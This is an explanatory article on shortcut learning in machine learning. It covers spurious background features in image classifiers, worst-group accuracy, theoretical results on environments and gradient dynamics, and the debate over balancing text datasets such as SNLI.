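# Shortcut learning from fixed datasets, and what dataset size and curation can do about it

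## What a shortcut is and how a fixed dataset permits it

Shortcut learning is a common way for machine-learning systems to fail. A system scores well on tests that resemble its training examples but breaks down when the setting changes a little, because it learned a different rule from the one its makers intended. The usual illustration is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such failures together, including pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital an X-ray came from. The paper uses *shortcut* to mean a rule that does well on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. The *intended solution* is the rule the makers want, which still works under the changed conditions.

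Animals take shortcuts too. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, reported that the horse answered 89% of 56 tests correctly when he could see the questioner, and 6% of 35 tests when blinders blocked his view. Hans was reacting to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made when his taps reached the right number.

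### Training as a search for low average error

Most machine learning follows a recipe known as empirical risk minimisation. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gave a compact statement of it in 1991. Inputs x arrive independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, and a "supervisor" attaches an output y to each. The learning machine can carry out any of a set of functions f(x, w), where w stands for its adjustable settings. A loss L(y, f(x, w)) measures the discrepancy between the supervisor's output and the machine's. The goal is the setting with the lowest expected loss, or risk:

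R(w) = ∫ L(y, f(x, w)) dP(x, y)

Nobody knows the distribution P, so nobody can compute R. Training puts in its place the average loss over the n examples at hand:

E(w) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w))

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, E is the fraction of training examples that the rule gets wrong. Neural networks train on smoother losses, but the aim is still a low average loss.

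Much of Vapnik's theory concerns how close E comes to R. Given enough examples relative to the flexibility of the set of functions, a rule that makes few errors on the training set will also make few errors on new examples from P. This guarantee covers only P, so it doesn't extend to photographs from another country or scans from another hospital.

Neither formula includes the makers' intention. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a bird classifier that receives images labelled "waterbird" or "landbird" but no information about what makes a bird one or the other. Its makers could hardly supply that information, since people use machine learning largely where they cannot write the rule down. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) observes that infinitely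 many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds. *Underspecification* means that many different rules fit both the training data and test data of the same kind equally well.

### Cows, camels and their backgrounds

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a study of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. It showed that recognition software identified cows on Alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled cows on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) added camels and turned the example into a thought experiment, in which a network reaches a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

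Suppose a dataset holds 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, and 95% of the photographs of each animal show it on its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. Examples that share a label and a background form a *group*, which gives four groups: 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass. The 50 photographs in the two small groups are *counterexamples*, because their background is the usual one for the other label.

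A rule that uses only the background labels 950 of the 1,000 photographs correctly. Its accuracy on any test is the share of animals that stand on their usual background. It therefore scores 95% again on an *in-distribution test*, whose examples come from the same source and are collected in the same way as the training data, but 0% on the two small groups. An *out-of-distribution test* draws its examples differently, so that the background no longer predicts the animal. If someone cuts the animals out and pastes them onto backgrounds picked at random, the rule scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

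A rule that reads the animal's shape would score 100% if every shape were perfectly legible, but some animals stand far off or behind a fence. If the best available shape rule is wrong on 6% of photographs, whatever the background, it scores 94%, and minimising average error selects the background rule, which scores 95%. Combining the two cues does not help if each gives a plain yes or no and their errors are independent. The background alone is right in 5.7% of all photographs and the shape alone in 4.7%, so the best combined rule follows the background whenever they disagree. A real network weighs graded evidence and would use some of each cue. Networks also tend to learn simple features first, which further favours the background.

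Average accuracy doesn't show this, but *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where a model does worst, does. It is 94% for the shape rule and zero for the background rule. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset they built for the purpose by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water scenes. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training produced a network with 97.3% average accuracy on the test pictures and 60.0% in the worst group. That 60.0% is well above the background rule's zero, so the network evidently used some features of the bird as well as the background.

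The same network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain how this can happen. A network with enough capacity can rely on the background for the large groups and memorise the exceptions. It then has zero training error but still misclassifies new waterbirds on land. In the cow and camel example, the network would memorise 50 of the 1,000 photographs.

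### Four nested classes of rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules into four classes, each contained in the one before it. The widest class holds every rule there is, most of them useless. Within it lie the rules that fit the training data, and within those the rules that also pass an in-distribution test. The innermost class is the intended solution, which passes out-of-distribution tests too. The cow-and-camel dataset supplies a specimen of each, here with shapes that are always legible:

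| Rule | Training data | In-distribution test | Random backgrounds | Worst group, in-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "cow" every time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Look the photograph up in a stored list; guess if it is new | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Read the background | 95% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Read the background, with the 50 exceptions stored | 100% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Read the shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

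The stored list is an example of *overfitting*, because it gives the right output on the training photographs but fails on new ones of the same kind. Practitioners routinely check for overfitting by splitting the data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. The list scores 100% on the training part but only 50% on the test part. The background rule passes this check, still scoring 95%, because a random split puts the same share of cows on grass into both parts.

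Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures well when they had the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched category. It had learned to classify by position rather than shape.

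At least three rules would have solved the training pictures: judging by shape, judging by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No in-distribution test can show which rule the network learned. In *Shortcuts*, an essay for general readers in The Gradient, Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis add that position and shape were equally valid solutions under the training set-up, so there was no reason to expect the network to favour shape, though most people do. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, the standard type for images, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

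Shortcuts also arise outside image data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example from graph theory, where the intended rule checks whether two points lie on the same cycle, exactly half its length apart. On the training inputs, checking only whether the points are connected gives the same answers, so nobody could tell from those inputs alone which rule a learner had found.

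Out-of-distribution tests break the link in different ways. *Noise or Signal* (2020) puts photographed objects on random backgrounds and compares the results with those for objects on new backgrounds from their own class, so that artefacts of the cutting and pasting affect both scores. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. It shows a visual cue that went with one task in training and asks for a different task. It also counts how often the robot attempts the task that belongs to the cue, because a low score alone does not prove a shortcut. A model may fail on a cow on a beach, for example, just because the cow is hard to see.

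A shortcut does not always lead to failure. At a farm where 99% of the cows stand on grass and 99% of the camels on sand, a rule that labels animals on grass as cows and animals on sand as camels is 99% accurate. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyzes a small mathematical model in which separate conditions determine whether training favors a shortcut, whether the model switches to it, and whether it fails on new data. The same trained rule can be harmless on one new source of data and fail on another.

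### Core features, spurious features and the makers' purpose

A *core feature* is a property of the input that the intended solution relies on, such as the animal's shape. A *spurious feature*, such as the background, correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the label means.

This is hard to define exactly. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes a conditional independence test, under which a feature is spurious if, during training but not in deployment, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. The test suits the version of the example in which shapes are legible only 94% of the time, because there the background adds information. Where shape fully determines the label, the background adds nothing even in training, so it is not spurious under this definition. The stars and moons fall outside the definition for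 the same reason.

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious correlation through an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious feature can match the label every time, and that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it counts as spurious. They seem right, because a dataset with no cows on sand at all is the worst case, and a definition ought to include it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field still has no unified formal definition.

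Part of the difficulty is that whether a feature is "spurious" depends on what the data is used for. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the makers of the bird classifier wanted to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without causation, but Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used the word that way. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is something a human would not use (53). Some papers gave more than one reason. The most common criterion, failure to generalise, is incomplete because papers rarely specify which new data they mean, and every correlation fails on some conceivable data.

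A background can also be good evidence. Cows graze on grass, so a person who saw a brown blur in a meadow would sensibly guess "cow". *Noise or Signal* trained models on backgrounds alone, and they reached 40–50% accuracy on nine classes, where random guessing gives 11%. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) removed the objects from pictures in 1,000 classes, and all 35 models it tested still beat the chance rate of 0.1%. Background information would help an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it would mislead a system that has to find stray cattle on a beach.

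### Counterexamples and curation

Once the makers of a dataset have decided that the background is spurious, the counterexamples become the most informative part of the dataset. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) considers a set of photographs in which 80% of the cows stand on grass. The other 20% are enough to show that grass cannot be what "cow" means, provided the learner accepts only rules that hold in every example. But if a few photographs are labelled "cow" and contain no cow, a learner this strict starts to discard the features of cows too. Minimising average error is the opposite extreme, because it allows the learner to rely on a pattern that holds in a large majority of examples despite the exceptions.

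Arjovsky and colleagues look for the missing information in where the data came from. Suppose 80% of the cows in photographs from one country stand on grass, and 90% in photographs from another. Each country is an *environment*, a source of data with its own conditions, and the difference in percentages suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Pooling and shuffling the photographs removes this evidence, but the practice is common. The makers of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike.

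Gathering more photographs in the same way does not change the percentages. A collection of 10,000 would contain 500 counterexamples, and the background rule would still score 95%, although memorising 500 exceptions takes more capacity than memorising 50. *Curation* changes the percentages, or the weight given to each photograph, by removing, reweighting or adding examples. With the original 1,000 photographs, the makers could discard 450 from each large group, leaving 100 in all. They could instead count every counterexample 19 times, or photograph 450 more cows on sand and 450 more camels on grass. Each method lowers the background rule's score on the training data to 50%, but requires somebody to have thought of the background first.

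## Mathematical results on why training settles on shortcuts

Training can settle on a shortcut for two reasons. The data may fit both the shortcut and the intended solution, so that even a perfect learner could not tell which was intended. Or the data may rule out the shortcut, but training still fails to find the intended solution. The first problem calls for different data, while changing the training method may help with the second.

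In the cow and camel example, the first problem arises when some of the animals' shapes are unclear, because a few counterexamples are then only weak evidence against relying on the background. When every shape is clear, the 50 counterexamples rule out the background as a reliable cue, and a network that still relies on it does so because of how it learns. When several rules fit the data equally well, which one the network learns can depend on chance factors such as the random seed.

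### What differences between environments can reveal

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first problem in a simplified linear model. Each example is a list of numbers, some of them core features and the rest spurious. The label is a weighted sum of the core features plus random noise, and this relation is the same in every environment. Each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and the multiple can differ between environments. Because the label is noisy, a few counterexamples can't show which features are spurious, but a learner can compare environments and look for features whose relation to the label never changes.

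Its success depends on γ (gamma), which measures how much the environments differ in their spurious features. Among examples with the same core features, each environment has its own average for a given spurious feature. γ is the typical gap between the highest and lowest of these averages, for the spurious feature where this gap is largest.

If the multiples are the same in every environment, γ is zero and the environments all have the same distribution. Every choice of features then looks equally stable, and the comparison cannot identify the core features even with unlimited data. In the example of the two countries, the same share of cows would stand on grass in both.

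If γ is above zero, the number of examples needed from each environment is roughly

n* = C · k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

- d is the number of dimensions in the input, and k the number that belong to the core features, which leaves d − k spurious ones.
- k(d − k) is the count of independent numbers it takes to specify which part of the input is core.
- |E| is the number of environments.
- C is a constant that depends on the noise and on how the features vary together.

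Some method finds the core features with an error that shrinks as the data grow when there are more than 2n* examples per environment, but every method has a large worst-case error when there are fewer than n*/2. For example, with two core dimensions, four spurious ones and eight environments, k(d − k)/|E| = 2 × 4 / 8 = 1. In this case n* is 6.25 C at γ = 0.4 and 25 C at γ = 0.2, so halving γ quadruples n*.

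Multiplying both sides by |E| gives the total across all environments, C · k(d − k)/γ², which does not depend on the number of environments. Using ten hospitals instead of two therefore does not reduce the total if the ten differ from each other no more than the two do. The formula also applies only if the environments differ in every spurious direction, which requires at least d − k + 1 environments, or five in this example.

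Zhou and colleagues illustrated the theory on synthetic data with 16 spurious dimensions and four environments, too few to meet that condition. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features that their method picked out from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples increased that share from 70% to 100%.

They also used ColoredMNIST, a version of the handwritten digits in which colour goes with the label. Here γ stood for the difference between training environments in how often the colour was wrong. Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed alongside their cow and camel example, looks for features on which a single classifier is the best one in every environment. At γ = 0.4, the accuracies on an out-of-distribution test were as follows:

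| Training examples in total | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Training that suppresses colour | Greyscale pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 74.5% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.5% | 93.0% |

The greyscale column shows how well a network performs without colour. Ordinary training scored 13 points below the greyscale network with 500 examples but only 3 points below it with 2,000, so more data helped when the environments differed.

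With 2,000 examples and γ = 0, worst-group accuracy was 54% for ordinary training and 61% for invariant risk minimisation. At γ = 0.8 the figures were 76% and 84%. Results were also better with 1,000 examples at γ = 0.4, at 69% and 76%, than with 2,000 at γ = 0. But ordinary training ignores which environment an example came from, and it gained almost as much from the higher γ as invariant risk minimisation, which uses this information. So something else probably changed along with γ, perhaps the overall strength of the link between colour and label.

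The core feature can also be identifiable in principle but take too much computation to find. Zhou and colleagues start from a search problem in which the label depends on one hidden core direction among many. They assume that no algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They then add a spurious feature to each example, with a strength that differs between two environments. Exhaustive search can find the core direction from a moderate number of examples, but under the assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can. The difficulty comes from the hidden core direction, not from the spurious feature. The result covers specially constructed cases and doesn't show that ordinary image datasets are this hard.

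### A logistic regression worked by hand

The second kind of failure appears even in one of the simplest classifiers. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. The core feature always has the same sign as the label, but its size is only 0.2. The spurious feature has size 1 and matches the label's sign in 95% of the examples. In a photo of an animal, the core feature could be the animal's shape, which is always recognizable but small, and the spurious feature could be the background that fills the rest of the image.

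Logistic regression multiplies the core feature by a weight c and the spurious feature by a weight s, adds the two, and answers with the sign of the sum. Multiplying the sum by the label gives the *margin*, which is positive when the answer is right. It takes only two values:

- on the 95% majority, m₁ = 0.2c + s
- on the 5% of counterexamples, m₂ = 0.2c − s

The loss on an example with margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that lowers the average loss. The gradient for a weight gives the size of that change. It depends on q = 1/(1 + eᵐ), the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label:

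- gradient for c = 0.2 × (0.95 q₁ + 0.05 q₂)
- gradient for s = 0.95 q₁ − 0.05 q₂

With both weights at zero, the model is undecided about everything and q₁ and q₂ are both 0.5. The first gradients are therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the core weight and 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45 for the spurious weight. The counterexamples do pull s the other way, but the majority outnumbers them 19 to 1. Repeating the calculation with steps of size 1 gives these values, rounded:

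| Steps | Core weight c | Spurious weight s | Gradient for c | Gradient for s | Margin on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1.92 | 0.03 | 0.07 | −1.82 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −2.4 |
| 600 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |

As s grows, the model becomes confident about the majority, and q₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.12 within ten steps. The majority supplied most of the gradient for the core weight c, so that gradient shrinks by two thirds before c has grown much. Only the counterexamples, which are 5% of the data, still produce large errors. If c stayed at zero, s would stop growing at ln 19 ≈ 2.94, where the gradients from the two groups cancel. Because c keeps growing slowly, s peaks slightly below that value and then declines.

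The model misclassifies every counterexample until about step 600. Without the spurious feature it would have classified every example correctly after the first step.

Dataset size does not affect this calculation, because the gradients of an average loss depend only on proportions. If the spurious feature is right 75% of the time, its first gradient falls to 0.25, and at 50% it is zero. This is the reason to balance the data, although balancing also has limits.

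### A slow approach to the right answer

In this example, gradient descent moves toward the intended solution. When some weighting classifies every training example correctly, larger weights can always reduce the loss further, so the weights grow without end and only their direction converges. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction approaches that of the *maximum-margin solution*, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

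Here the constraints are 0.2c + s ≥ 1 and 0.2c − s ≥ 1. Any spurious weight raises one group's margin by exactly as much as it lowers the other's, so the smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are c = 5 and s = 0. This is the maximum-margin solution, and it ignores the spurious feature.

Training approaches the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but the distance to that direction shrinks only as 1/ln t. In the worked example, s falls towards ½ ln 19, about 1.47, rather than zero, while c grows ever more slowly. By around step 1,750 the model classifies every training example correctly, but the spurious feature still contributes half as much to the sum as the core feature, so a background signal more than twice as strong as any in training could reverse the model's answer. Reducing the spurious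 feature's contribution to a tenth of the core feature's takes about 140 million steps.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied the same combination of a perfect core feature and an imperfect spurious one. They proved that the delay increases with the strength of the spurious correlation and vanishes when there is none. To test this on neural networks, they made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicates add no new information and leave the maximum-margin solution unchanged, but the networks trained on them relied more on the spurious feature.

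Gradient descent is slow to approach the maximum-margin solution partly because of how its step sizes are chosen. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) cites a proof that more aggressive step sizes give a convergence rate of 1/t, so the logarithmic rate comes from ordinary fixed steps rather than from the data.

### When the maximum margin favours the shortcut

Real images have many more than two features, and the maximum-margin solution may then rely on the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed to separate handwritten digits by shape grow with the number of images. Using the spurious feature for the large majority of images and shape only for the few counterexamples therefore takes smaller weights than using shape for all of them. This complicates the idea that more data will help, because the weights needed to classify the whole set by shape grow too. The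 outcome depends on the ratio of counterexamples to other images.

A classifier can also use random features to fit the training examples that its shortcut gets wrong. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features each. One feature, of size 1, always matched the label. Another, of size 10, matched it 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On a test in which the large feature matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, worse than guessing, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

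The classifier used the large spurious feature to classify most examples and recognised the hundred or so counterexamples by their noise features. Puli and colleagues proved that this combination needs smaller weights than relying on the core feature when the counterexamples are few, the spurious feature is large and there are enough noise features. The classifier memorised the counterexamples with only 300 weights for 1,000 training examples, although such memorisation is often blamed on networks having more weights than training examples.

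Puli and colleagues changed the loss rather than the data. Ordinary logistic loss keeps falling as a margin grows, so it doesn't penalize a huge margin on the majority alongside a small one on the counterexamples. They designed losses that rise again once a margin passes a set level, which pushes all margins towards the same value. In the worked example, equal margins require 0.2c + s = 0.2c − s, so s must be zero. They proved the corresponding result for their own linear model when examples outnumber features, and the new losses also reduced shortcut learning in several image and text tasks. At least in these cases, the data contained the information needed to avoid the shortcut, but training with the usual loss didn't use it.

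### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Earlier research had described both halves of the worked example. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of networks to learn simple features before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them. Nagarajan and colleagues describe two lines of work. One, which includes a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues, studied spurious and core features that both predict the label perfectly. The spurious feature in those models is simpler, so gradient descent relies on it more than on the core feature. The other assumed that the core feature is unreliable, so the most accurate rule has to use both features. The worked example makes neither assumption. Its core feature predicts the label perfectly, its spurious feature does not, and both are equally simple in form. A difference in size between the two features is enough to produce the shortcut.

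The table's fourth column shows the effect called *gradient starvation*. Once one feature has reduced the loss on most examples, little gradient is left for learning any other. Tachet des Combes and colleagues used the term in 2018, and Pezeshki and colleagues developed the theory in 2021. Simplicity bias determines which feature is learned first, and gradient starvation explains why the other is learned slowly afterward.

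*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training. Roughly, the spurious feature must be stronger than the core feature even after its strength is reduced to account for the examples in which it misleads. The worked example easily meets this condition. Its spurious feature is five times as large as the core feature and is right 95% of the time, so the reduction only multiplies its strength by 0.9.

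*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that its authors know of no generic solution to simplicity bias. It proposes training a network, finding the main directions in its weights, and then training again with those directions blocked, so that the network has to use other features. This worked in a test case with extreme simplicity bias. The method produces more varied features, but a person or another method must still determine which ones are core.

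### A neural network that learns the shortcut first

Unlike a linear classifier, a neural network learns its own features during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes this process mathematically from start to finish in a two-layer network.

Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the spurious feature. It equals the label in all but a share λ (lambda) of the examples, called counterexamples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a batch of examples rather than the whole dataset. Every batch is new, so the network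 cannot rely on memorizing the counterexamples.

Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, the signs fall into line. Each unit in the network has a weight on the spurious feature and a weight on its own output, and the two come to have the same sign.
2. The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but they receive a much smaller push at each step, smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on a typical example is simply the third number.
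3. The last phase takes up most of the training. The margins on the majority are now large, so the spurious weights grow more slowly. The same large margins suppress the growth of the XOR weights exponentially, which is gradient starvation again.

The theorem shows that as d increases, the trained network's accuracy on the majority approaches 100% and its accuracy on the counterexamples approaches zero. This happens after roughly as many examples as an earlier analysis had found sufficient for learning XOR when no spurious feature is present, so the presence of an easier rule, rather than a shortage of examples, kept the network from learning the intended one.

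The proof assumes that the share λ of counterexamples shrinks faster than 1/ln d as d grows. Only the last phase needs this assumption, and the worked example shows why. Spurious weights stop growing when the pull of the counterexamples matches that of the majority, which happens at a margin of ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 5%, this is ln 19, the same limit as before. If λ keeps shrinking as d grows, the limit keeps rising, and the spurious weights keep growing until training ends.

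LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the outcome is better if λ stays fixed. In simulations with 100 numbers per example and a large enough share of counterexamples, the spurious weights grew, stopped and then shrank. Several units learned XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Some units specialised in XOR, while others still kept the spurious feature.

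A simplified calculation for a single unit suggests how much the share of counterexamples, λ, affects the speed of learning. Once the spurious weight has levelled off, the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.28 for λ = 5% and 0.05 for λ = 0.5%. With a tenth of the counterexamples, learning the intended rule therefore takes more than five times as long. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved that a whole network behaves this way, and their theorem covers only two-layer networks with inputs of +1 and −1 and one spurious feature at a time.

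### The same data with different training settings

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, a theoretical paper from the same year, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about SGD. It agrees that shortcuts have an early advantage, but according to its theorems, training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours core features in the long run. The two results may be compatible, because LaBonte and Muthukumar require very large batches so that random variation between batches has little effect, which makes their training similar to full-dataset training.

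Step size matters in experiments too. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a range of datasets with spurious features, including a version of the stars and moons in which 10% of the pictures were counterexamples. Networks trained with larger steps relied less on the spurious features. The researchers attribute this to counterexamples that the network gets wrong with high confidence, which become important when steps are large. The two-feature linear model in the worked example does not capture this benefit, because a larger fixed step size would mostly move it along the same path faster.

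## The argument over whether a dataset can be fully balanced

The cow and camel dataset has one known spurious feature to balance, the background. A text dataset contains thousands of different words, and any of them may appear more often with one label than with the others. In 2021 and 2022, language researchers argued over whether anyone could balance a dataset for every word at once, and whether doing so would be a good idea.

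### A standard for every word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set the strictest standard. In a task that tests the understanding of language, they argued, no single word should predict the label on its own. In symbols,

p(y | xᵢ) = 1/|Y|

where xᵢ is the presence of a word, y is a label and |Y| is the number of labels. With three labels, the examples that contain "cat" should split into exact thirds, and so should those that contain "not" or any other word.

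Their main test case was SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 training examples. Each example pairs a premise sentence with a hypothesis sentence, and its label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Although the word "nobody" cannot determine the label by itself, *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that it appeared in 2,368 training examples labeled as contradictions and only 13 with another label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues) found that SNLI has so many clues of this kind that a simple classifier could label about 67% of it correctly from the hypothesis alone.

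The standard is harder to accept for film reviews. Gardner and colleagues grant that a review containing "amazing" is usually positive, and that a system that only has to sort reviews benefits from using the word. Their standard is for people who want to know whether a machine understands how sentiment is expressed, including through sarcasm and negation. As with the birds and their habitats, whether the correlation is spurious depends on the purpose.

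### Why real text breaks the condition

Gardner and colleagues describe the bias of human annotators as selective rejection. An annotator draws examples from a balanced source and, whenever "amazing" appears with a negative label, discards the example with probability r and draws again. Suppose the source offers 100 positive and 100 negative examples with the word, and r is 0.5. The annotator keeps all the positive ones and 50 of the negative ones, so two thirds of the examples with "amazing" are now positive. In general, with two labels, the probability that an example with the word is positive is p = 1/(2 − r). This doesn't depend on the number of examples, so collecting more of them in the same way leaves the correlation just as strong.

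The model stands in for many different habits. For instance, crowd workers who have to write a contradiction often just negate the premise. Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if they all pick up the same habit from the instructions. Other correlations come from the source material. SNLI's premises describe photographs, and a photograph rarely shows whether something is a person's favourite, which probably explains why "favorite" is one of the strongest signs of the neutral label.

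Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, showed that the condition fails even without any such bias. Suppose that half of a set of reviews like "the pizza was delicious" are positive, and that one in ten uses a negation, whatever its sentiment. Negation then doesn't predict sentiment, but 90% of the reviews with a favourable adjective are positive. To make the adjective uninformative too, half of all reviews would need a negation, so people would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was great". A realistic grammar has many more constraints of this kind, and Eisenstein concludes that full balance is extremely rare.

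### A significance test with three labels

To find the words that break the condition, Gardner and colleagues compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share under perfect balance, which is 1/3 for SNLI. The denominator is how far p̂ typically deviates from p₀ by chance.

Suppose a word occurs in 400 examples and 42% of them have the same label. The typical chance deviation is √(0.222/400), or 2.36 percentage points. The observed share is 8.67 points above the expected one third, so z is about 3.7. For a word that occurs in 40,000 examples, the typical chance deviation is ten times smaller, so a label share of only 34.2% gives the same z.

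A z of 3.7 would be strong evidence that a single word picked in advance is unbalanced. But SNLI has a vocabulary of 28,000 words, and several could reach 3.7 by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their 1% significance level by 28,000, which raises the threshold to a z of about 5. A word that occurs 400 times crosses this threshold when about 45% of its occurrences have the same label. The required share falls to 37% for a word that occurs 4,000 times and 34.5% for one that occurs 40,000 times.

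Larger datasets therefore make smaller correlations detectable. When Gardner and colleagues kept only 24% of SNLI, far fewer words crossed the threshold. But the correlations do not grow with the dataset, and a detectable one may be of little use to a model. If a word appears with its favoured label 34.2% of the time, always choosing that label when the word appears beats random guessing by less than one percentage point.

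Gardner and colleagues also checked whether models respond to these words. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word alone to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. Some of the high-z words were everyday words with slight deviations, such as "for" and "to". But "nobody" has a z of about 68 and was very probably on the list for contradictions, so the averages don't show how much a slight deviation matters. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a lone word is an unnatural input.

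### From single words to pairs

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, replied that balancing single words removes too little and balancing everything removes too much. They begin with a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Every word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the standard for single words. A model can fit it by learning what the words mean, but it can also memorise the four word pairs. A model that memorises them will call "not very good" positive, because that phrase contains "very good", and will have no basis for classifying "good" on its own. To prevent this, the dataset's makers would also have to balance pairs of words, and then longer combinations.

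Schwartz and Stanovsky's next example is the XOR rule, which labels a pair of binary digits by whether they differ. The dataset is already balanced for single digits, since each digit appears equally often with both labels. To balance the pairs too, its makers would have to add every input again with the opposite label, and then nobody could learn anything from the data. The same happens to any text dataset once its makers balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest document. They leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing could remove all the spurious correlations and still keep enough to learn from.

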